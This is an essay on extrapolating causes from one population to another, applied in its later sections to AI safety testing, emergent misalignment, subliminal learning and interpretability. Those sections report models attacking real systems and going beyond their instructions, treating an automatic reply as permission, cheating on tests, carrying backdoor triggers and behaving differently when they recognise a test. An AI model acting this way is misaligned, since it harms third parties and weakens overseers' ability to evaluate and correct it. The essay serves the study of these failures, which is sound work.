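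Reiss argued that learning about a target indirectly, through a source study, is worthwhile only if the extrapolation is reliable enough, and these results suggest that in development economics it often is not. The forecasts tested carried over a foreign result unchanged, which is close to simple induction, so the results count against that method but not against extrapolation that corrects for known differences.

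Reweighting might not have helped much, though. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, argue that in important cases effects differ because of features of a whole economy or its institutions, rather than the characteristics of individuals. If every household in a microcredit trial can also borrow from the same state bank, researchers cannot learn from the trial, even by reweighting the households, what microcredit would do where no such bank exists. An economist who understands why the loans help might ask about other lenders, but Pritchett and Sandefur did not test whether such reasoning produces good forecasts.

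The comparison applies only to programmes already used in the target population, so it could not help with a first distribution of bed nets. The ranking could also differ for other programmes, because local bias varies. Pritchett and Sandefur warn against analogies with clinical medicine, where the effect of a drug may vary less between countries than the effect of a school.

An analyst can use both local and foreign estimates, and Pritchett recommends drawing on all the available evidence. Averaging helps if the errors run in opposite directions. A local estimate that is 3 points too high and a foreign one that is 5 points too low average to 1 point too low. But if both are too high by those amounts, their average is 4 points too high, which is worse than the local estimate alone. Knowing why each estimate might be wrong would help an analyst decide how to combine them.

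### Testing the methods against each other

None of this work compares mechanistic and statistical forecasts of the same targets. The regulators who assessed CT-P13 did not also make a statistical forecast, and the economists and statisticians did not ask anyone to forecast from mechanisms.

Researchers could make the comparison by adapting the method that Jin and colleagues used. They would need a programme, such as a food supplement for children, that dozens of sites had each tested in a randomised trial. They would release the results from half the sites and seal the rest. Several teams would then forecast the effect at each sealed site. One would use the average from the open sites, and another would reweight those results to match the sealed site's families. A third would receive reports on how the programme was likely to work there, including who prepares the meals and how well the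 staff are trained, but no data on children's weight. Where local families already used a similar supplement, a fourth team could compare them with families who did not.

Each team would have to submit its forecasts, with uncertainty ranges, before the organisers opened the results. This rule matters most for the team that reasons about mechanisms, because people can easily find a mechanism to explain a result they already know.

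The third team might win only because it had more information. To check this, the organisers could give the same reports to another team of statisticians, who would turn them into variables and reweight by those as well. If the new team did equally well, the third team's advantage would come from knowing what to measure rather than from reasoning about mechanisms case by case. The organisers should also count the cost of the reports, since the other teams could have spent that money on larger surveys.

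Scoring would have to allow for chance errors in the sealed trials. If each trial has a standard error of 3 points, even a perfect forecast will have a mean squared error of about 9. If a team scores 25, only about 16 of that comes from its own forecasting errors, so its typical error is about 4 points rather than 5.

The organisers should score warnings separately, because many critics trust mechanistic knowledge mainly as a reason not to extrapolate. Suppose a team flags 10 of 40 sites as places where the average will be badly wrong. If it is badly wrong at 6 of those 10 and at 6 of the other 30, the warnings were useful, because the failure rate was 60 per cent at the flagged sites and 20 per cent at the rest. But four of the warnings were false alarms, and the team missed half the failures.

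Comparing two methods at a small number of sites would provide little evidence about which predicts better. If they were equally good, a given one would still come closer to the actual result at 18 or more of 30 sites about 18 per cent of the time, by chance. For 120 or more of 200 sites, the same proportion, the probability is about 0.3 per cent. Those 200 sites would have to cover many different programmes, because a team that misunderstands one programme will probably make the same mistake at every site. They would also have to include populations that differ a great deal, or simple induction would look better than it is.

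Suspected carcinogens cannot be studied in sealed trials. Toxicologists could instead receive only the animal and mechanistic evidence that existed before the decisive human studies, and forecast what those studies would find. Acrylonitrile, which IARC reclassified in 2024, would be a suitable test case. The organisers would have to hide the names of the chemicals, and an experienced toxicologist might recognise many of them anyway.

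## What behavioural tests show about failures in other AI models

When an AI model fails, its developer wants to know whether other models will fail for the same reason. The source population is the language model in which someone has found a failure and its cause. The target population may be a later version, a fine-tune (a model made by training an existing one further on new data), or the same model deployed with different instructions, tools and safeguards.

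A behavioural test records a model's outputs or actions without examining its internal computations, which interpretability researchers study. If behavioural tests are enough, developers do not need the knowledge of mechanisms that Steel and Williamson ask of toxicologists.

### Where the cause can lie

A failure may come from the deployment set-up, such as a network connection that someone left open. It may also come from the training data or the reward, which is the score that makes some behaviour more likely during training, or from the learned computation, which is what the trained parameters do with an input. These causes form a chain, because training affects behaviour only through the parameters, and the parameters produce behaviour only in some set-up. Each cause requires an investigator to check something different in the target. An engineer can look for an open connection, and a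 developer can search the training records, but nobody can identify a tendency simply by reading the parameters.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of them had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. In these tests, the models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On that account, the main cause was in the set-up, and it is easy to check for in any other test.

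The three models behaved differently, however. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic warned that this was not a controlled comparison, but considered the pattern consistent with more advanced models responding better.

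Further tests changed both conclusions. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes restarting the models from chosen points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued to attack when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the edits included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The encouraging trend had depended on a single run in which the research model stopped. That model continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

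Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' tendencies to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing and to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company found no single root cause of the biased reasoning in its training. The bias appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on. Adding exercises meant to teach better behaviour reduced it in a separate test. The investigators therefore know precisely what in the set-up caused the incidents, but can only partly explain the cause in training.

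Another incident that July allows a fairer comparison because several models faced the same set-up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tested seven models on two simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, which developed one of the models, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. The instructions specified which networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

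The other five models took no such actions, so internet access alone does not explain the failures. But if the runs were evenly divided, each model had only about 17, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would have about a 17 per cent chance of showing no failures in that many runs. The comparison also weakens Anthropic's forecast that its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. AISI's instructions did so, at least in part, and Mythos 5 still went out of scope.

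### Testing the target directly

The best argument against requiring interpretability is that developers rarely need to extrapolate in the way toxicologists do. A developer can run the new model in a simulation thousands of times, resetting it to the same state before each run and changing one sentence of its instructions. A doctor can't do this with a patient, even in a single-patient trial, because the patient changes between treatments.

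Anthropic's reruns show how much such tests can reveal about causes. The researchers edited the evidence, left everything else unchanged, and learned that Opus 4.7 responds to questions of authorisation. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it requires no theory of what the parameters do. Researchers can then try the same edit on any other model, so the finding about Opus 4.7 need only suggest what to test. Reiss similarly advises researchers in other sciences to start from a hypothesis about the target.

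A cause outside the model is even easier to check for. An engineer can inspect the connection to find out whether the misconfiguration could affect a new model. This kind of check can also distinguish between failures that look alike. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face after escaping a test environment through an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic says that its own models used a path that was already open. Closing open paths would have prevented the second kind of incident but not the first, and we can work that out without examining the internals of either company's models.

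Direct tests can also measure how much models differ. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in the simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The failure also occurred in the newer models, but extrapolating Mythos 5's rate to them would have overestimated how often.

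This argument holds for an existing model in a situation that someone has thought to test. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem because it had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Developers also have to make decisions about models they have not yet trained, and customers fine-tune models in ways the developer never sees. These cases require extrapolation, and it is unclear what could justify it other than knowledge of the learned computation.

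### A narrow lesson with broad effects

One possible justification is that the same training causes the same failure in many different models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

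Comparison groups helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the request explained that it was for a security lesson. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and the context in which the model learned to write it mattered. Betley and colleagues could establish this by changing the training data and observing the models' answers.

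The effect also appeared in models from other developers, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen, though it was weaker in several of them. By the reasoning from robustness that Parkkinen and Williamson apply to animal species, these results give good grounds to expect that flawed code could have some effect on an untested model, but poor grounds to expect a rate of 20 per cent. Agreement between different developers' models may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. The evidence about DEHP from rats and mice overlapped in a similar way.

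Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report variation within a single model, where the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They tried different training schedules to look for versions that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong examples. The fine-tuned models' scores usually differed from the original model's, but there were signs that the two were positively correlated, so differences between questions may come partly from the original model rather than from the new data. They also report that internal measurements taken before fine-tuning could help predict the scores after it.

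These experiments are a warning for developers who want to know whether a customer's fine-tuned model is safe, because the original model's good behaviour did not last after brief training on insecure code. Nobody could have predicted this by simple induction, since hardly anyone had a specific reason, before Betley and colleagues published, to think that insecure code would change a model's answers about people.

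### Ancestry in place of mechanism

Biologists who argue from evolutionary relatedness have to infer the family tree, but AI developers usually have a record of how their models are related. A fine-tuned model starts with the parameters of an existing model, called its base model, and a short course of training changes them only a little. We can therefore expect the two models to compute many things in the same way, even if we don't know how they compute them.

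In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues provided experimental evidence of how much a model's ancestry can matter. They instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The data didn't mention cats, but the student sometimes acquired the obsession. In a version with owls, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 to about 60 per cent.

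The transfer depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. When their base models differed, the same harmless-looking numbers generally had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues found an exception between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which fits the pattern because the two models reportedly started training from the same parameters.

A short derivation shows why a common starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change, Δ. On a given input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter at the starting point. One small step of training to imitate the teacher moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

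Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves either partly towards the teacher or not in the teacher's direction at all. This holds whether the input concerns cats or numbers. If the student starts from unrelated parameters, it has a different table J and the expression is no longer a square, so the student may move towards the teacher or away from it. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. Their result does not predict which traits will transfer during ordinary training, or how strongly.

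Shared ancestry here provides some of the justification for extrapolating that philosophers look for in a shared mechanism, and nobody has to find the part of the model that represents cats. If a developer learns that data from one model passed a bad trait to its sibling, the developer has reason to keep that data away from other models with the same base, and less reason to worry about unrelated ones.

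There is some dispute about whether ancestry is enough to predict the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers studied models with publicly available parameters because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If they are right, two students with the same base model could respond differently to the same numbers if they were fine-tuned differently. The fine-tuning method would then be a supporting factor in Cartwright's sense, and forecasts based on ancestry alone would sometimes fail.

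Ancestry is also a proxy, like the language score that stood in for age, and it gets worse as training continues. The experiments with flawed code show how quickly a fine-tuned model can start behaving differently from its parent. A shared base model therefore better supports claims about how two models will respond to the same new training than claims that a fine-tuned model is still as safe as its parent.

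### How much a clean record proves

Developers who test a model directly still have to infer how it will behave in use from how it behaved in the tests. Suppose that a model completes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest rate that remains compatible with it at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

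At that rate, a model that carries out a million similar tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need to run about three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and a model tends to fail either in most repetitions of a situation or in none, the effective number of tests is closer to 30. The upper limit is then nearly 10 per cent.

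Above all, the tests must resemble the deployment. In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had an 88 per cent chance of including none of the six. Yet Mythos 5 failed about 80 per cent of the time in the simulation of one of these incidents. An average over many situations can be low even if failure is likely in a few of them, just as the average result of the carotid trial obscured the benefit of surgery to some patients. Finding such situations takes fewer tests if investigators know what sets them apart than if they test at random, and here they learned that from the incidents.

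Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a deliberate trigger. It gave misaligned answers when a particular phrase appeared in the request and otherwise seemed normal. A tester who did not know the phrase could run any number of ordinary tests without finding the problem.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, much as the opioid trial may have changed how patients took their drugs. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never fails in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. The tester usually does not know how many tests the model recognised.

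Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in reality. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real, so the rate of 30 per cent may be too high. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic says its claims in July about what its models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models wrote.

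Supporters of interpretability can most reasonably claim that behavioural tests are insufficient when two internal states lead to the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere, because no number of tests will tell them apart. Anthropic examined internal activity in the Mythos 5 run but found only weak evidence that the model's statements might be inconsistent with its internal state. Better simulations and closely monitored tests in real deployments are partial alternatives to examining internal activity.

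### Two versions in two kinds of test

Whether a newer model fails more or less often than its predecessors has to be measured, and the result can depend on the test. In September 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. AISI placed Astra in a simulated security exercise with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In some runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which is an attack that reaches its victims through software they install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI's own summary says that attack activity was more frequent than in previous OpenAI models.

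A forecast that applied Sol's rate to Astra would have been too low by a factor of more than four, and one based on GPT-5.5 would have missed the behaviour altogether. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. Part of Astra's rate may therefore come from the set-up, which AISI could test by sending a refusal instead. When AISI gave clearer instructions, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside the stated limits.

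OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own tests, in which Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one such simulation produced 34 serious warnings for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If Sol attempted the same number of tasks, its rate was about twice as high. Even in that simulation, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

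Both sets of results may be correct. Office tasks and attacks in a security exercise are different target populations, and the change from Sol to Astra seems to have reduced failures in the first and increased them in the second. A finding that Astra is safer than Sol in one therefore can't be extrapolated to the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, so they too may be a poor guide to Astra's behaviour outside a simulation.

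### The European test for a "similarly safe" model

European regulation already contains a rule for extrapolating safety from one model to another. Developers can voluntarily use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A provider that signs the Code must normally have independent outside experts evaluate a model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this status can also exempt the provider from publishing summaries of safety documents.

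The provider has to meet three conditions:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

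This is mostly simple induction, applied to a finding of acceptable risk. The Code improves on simple induction by requiring the provider to look for such reasons. The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, but for another company's model only if the provider has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. The provider must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, though the Code gives no figure. These requirements answer part of Fuller's objection to arguments from ignorance.

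The benchmark condition adds a direct comparison with a safe reference model. This suits risks that depend on ability, since a model that knows less about pathogens than the reference model will probably give a would-be attacker less help. It suits loss of control less well, because a model can be no more capable than the reference model and still be more likely to exceed its instructions. The third condition covers such tendencies, but only if the provider knows about them. Even a benchmark designed to count dangerous actions could easily miss a rare one if it contained only a few hundred tasks.

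None of the conditions requires a common base model or evidence about internal computations, so a fine-tune and an unrelated model qualify on the same terms. Knowledge of causes has the negative role that Pérez-González and Iranzo prefer, which is to provide reasons to doubt an extrapolation. For example, a provider that knew about the work on emergent misalignment would have a specific reason to re-examine a model it had fine-tuned on insecure code, even if the benchmark scores had not changed.

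The evidence about the reference model may also be weaker than the word "safe" suggests. A reference model must have either completed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. An older model needs no full assessment if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The provider is then extrapolating to a new model because it knows of no problems in the old one and no differences between the two. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find a replacement or complete the assessments it skipped.

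## Whether the internal causes of AI failures carry over

A behavioural test can reveal a failure only once the model has failed. Toxicologists can look for the DNA damage that precedes tumours. If researchers could find a similarly early sign inside an AI model, they could learn that a fine-tuned model has the cause of a failure before anyone has seen it fail. This is the strongest reason to think that interpretability can justify extrapolations that behavioural tests cannot.

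### An early sign in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, reports a possible sign of this kind. Emergent misalignment is the broad effect of narrow training on flawed code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then compared the activations of the fine-tuned models with those of the original. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, broke them down into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text.

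Wang and colleagues gave the name "toxic persona" to a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when they amplified this feature, and several misaligned fine-tunes of it gave fewer when they suppressed it. They did not test either intervention in a model with a different parent.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples were bad, or 75 per cent of the code examples. The toxic persona feature was already much more active with 5 per cent bad examples, when the model still scored zero for misalignment. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. This model also scored zero for misalignment, but the feature was more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. In other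 tests, the cheating model was more likely to remove safety checks and to give confident answers that required tools it did not have.

The feature indicates that training has pushed a model in a dangerous direction, much as DNA damage indicates exposure to a carcinogen. This evidence does not show that the feature predicts failure, because the models with 5 per cent bad data did not fail the test, and the ones that failed were different models with more bad data. Behavioural tests also caught the cheating model once someone thought to test for deception. But without the raised feature, a developer who had seen only the first score would have had no reason to look further.

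### Five ways for mechanisms to be alike

Before extrapolating an internal cause, an investigator needs to know what would count as the same cause in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which parts of two models can correspond:

- Function: they do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
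- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other parts of the model in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of the model's parameters or activations.

Trott considers function the minimum standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement in the other respects can make a claim of sameness more convincing.

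He tested two of the five, position and development, on attention heads. These are components that control how strongly each earlier token (a word or part of a word) affects the processing of the current one. Some heads attend mostly to the token immediately before. Trott measured this tendency in each head as

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. He used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size he compared nine models that had started training from different random parameters, known as seeds.

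Strong attention to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in models of every size, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. It began slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher in larger models. The position of the heads responsible varied more. In the smallest model, the heads that attended most strongly to the previous token were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and there was little agreement in position between model sizes.

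Trott measured attention patterns in small models, not failures. He points out that he did not investigate what the attention heads contributed to the models' predictions, so he did not test whether the models are alike in the way he considers necessary. The curves for models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, but this may overstate how closely their timing agreed, because any two curves that start low, rise steeply and level off will be highly correlated. All the models also learned from the same data, which may have determined the timing.

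The variation in position matters less for a fine-tune, because it starts with its parent's parameters. If a head in layer 21 of the parent does a certain job, the same head is the obvious place to look in the fine-tune. If a developer trains a new version from a new random start, a different head may do that job, and investigators have to search for it again.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon make extrapolation unnecessary by letting researchers examine each new model directly. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models are similar and different. Developers deciding whether to train a model also can't examine it, because it doesn't exist yet.

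### Shared directions and shared heads

Most internal studies of emergent misalignment look for a direction, meaning a pattern in the activations that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. A common way to calculate it is

v = average activations for misaligned answers − average activations for aligned answers.

Researchers can add v to a model's activations to see whether the model becomes misaligned. They can also remove the activations' component in the direction of v. If h is the list of activations and v has length one, this leaves h − (h · v)v.

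According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used this method to make an aligned model misaligned by adding the direction, and to make many different misaligned models better aligned by removing it. They therefore intervened in more than one model, but all the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, according to Syed's *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

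Models could share a misalignment direction even if different components produced it in each. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, respectively. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

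They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 51 to 12.5 per cent in the finance model, from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports model and from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical model. Replacing other heads in the same layers did not reduce misaligned answers in the finance or sports model, but in the medical model it produced about a third of the reduction achieved by replacing the top five. These rates come from only nine questions.

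Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another. They measured how much more probable each model found a fixed misaligned answer than an aligned one. In the finance model, this score was 0.013 normally and −0.107 with the original model's heads. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037, so the transplant restored

(−0.037 + 0.107) / (0.013 + 0.107) = 58 per cent

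of the effect. Averages for the six possible transplants ranged from 59 to 119 per cent when Haseeb and Tahir calculated the ratio for each question separately. This is good evidence that the heads do similar work in all three models, although the researchers did not check whether the transplants changed what the models wrote.

However, models fine-tuned from the same parent do not always share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tunes of Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the training data seems to matter as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice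 as computer code and trained a Qwen model on it, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the one from the original advice.

The medical fine-tune of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code fine-tune raised it to 15.3 per cent. A developer who used the code model's direction to repair the medical model would therefore have more than tripled the failure rate. The experiment did not test removing a random direction, so it is unclear whether the increase came from removing that particular direction or from disturbing the model at all.

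Syed's experiments show why translated directions need to be compared with random or unrelated ones. Syed fine-tuned small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on the same insecure code, and counted how many of their answers to 115 non-coding questions contained code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51, while random directions had little effect in three of the four models. Syed then translated each direction into the other models' activations with a fitted linear map. In six of the twelve pairings, the translated direction reduced the count by 13 to 46, but random or unrelated directions reduced it about as much. Someone who tested only the translated directions would have wrongly concluded that they had found a shared cause.

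Two further studies leave the matter unsettled. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that, in several models, fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of feature, including those for sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. But the researchers sorted the features by their descriptions, and features with similar descriptions may function differently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. It also reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

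### A cause already present in the parent

All of these directions come from models that someone had already made misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause in the parent 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the speaker's supposed character. Nadaf found that this difference took a similar form across four unrelated subjects.

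Nadaf then removed this set of directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original parent model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. The interventions in the parent and the fine-tune had consistent effects, and Nadaf identified the cause before the failure existed.

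But the intervention also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have blocked the harmful training's effect as a whole, not just its spread to other subjects. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model after harmful fine-tuning, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. In Steel's terms, the directions look more like a bottleneck for learning the failure than for producing it afterwards.

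Nadaf also tried to repair a misaligned model by editing the directions out of its parameters. The edited model was as easy to push back into misalignment as before, and about 97 per cent of the structure had re-formed where Nadaf had removed it. A developer who judges a repair only by ordinary behavioural tests could miss this.

### Several explanations for one network

So far, the argument has assumed that a model has one internal cause to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There is more than one way to work this out:

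(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Looking inside a network may not reveal which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible procedures could perfectly pass the standard tests for the same network, including tests in which researchers changed internal values and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. The same procedure could also fit several different parts of the network.

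When more than one explanation fits the same network, it is harder to say that two models share a mechanism. Suppose that explanations P and Q both fit one network, and Q and R both fit another. An investigator who finds P in the first and R in the second will report different mechanisms, while one who finds Q in both will report the same mechanism, and the tests will support both reports equally. To address this, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares families of circuits instead of single circuits, where a circuit is the part of a network that carries out a behaviour.

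Méloux and colleagues discuss a more practical standard, on which an explanation only has to support correct predictions or successful interventions. This suits extrapolation quite well, because a developer who wants to repair a fine-tuned model mainly needs to know whether the same intervention will work there. But two explanations that are equally good for the parent model can support opposite predictions about the fine-tuned one, for example if one attributes a failure to a component that the new training altered and the other to a component it left alone. An investigator who has found only one of them will not know that the other supports the opposite prediction.

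Larger models show a related kind of redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. In most cases the model then began its answer with the intermediate one, "Simba", whereas changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neuron in common each did so alone.

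The neurons' effects mostly added up, so these models do not necessarily contain several incompatible mechanisms. The neurons may all contribute to the same decision, with several different combinations each enough to determine it. Even so, a developer who disables one group of neurons in a fine-tune may leave enough of the others to cause the same failure. Each group's effect also held when Yavuz rephrased the same question, but it was much weaker on other questions.

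Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a part of a model can be mistaken for a specific cause. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, and the effect carried over to new questions about capitals. But giving the neurons the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied from question to question. The neurons supplied something the model needed for all the questions and apparently held no information about any particular city. A component can therefore work identically in a parent model and its fine-tuned version without being the specific cause of a failure they share.

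### Comparing a fine-tune with its parent

Together, these studies provide most of the tools for Steel's comparative process tracing, although none was designed to apply it. Suppose a developer discovers a failure in a model that a customer has already fine-tuned for another purpose. The developer first looks for the internal cause in the parent model and tests it by intervening, with random directions and values from unrelated questions as controls.

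Next, the developer chooses which stages to compare. The developer can measure exactly how much the parameters changed at each stage, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, the component linked to the reckless persona made up only 0.3 per cent of the total change in parameters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment.

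The training data may be a better guide. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to questions closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is for groups of up to 20 questions at the best layer for each model, so forecasts for single questions would be less accurate. But a developer can calculate the distances before fine-tuning begins and use them to estimate which of the original model's behaviours the new training is most likely to disturb, and therefore which stages to compare.

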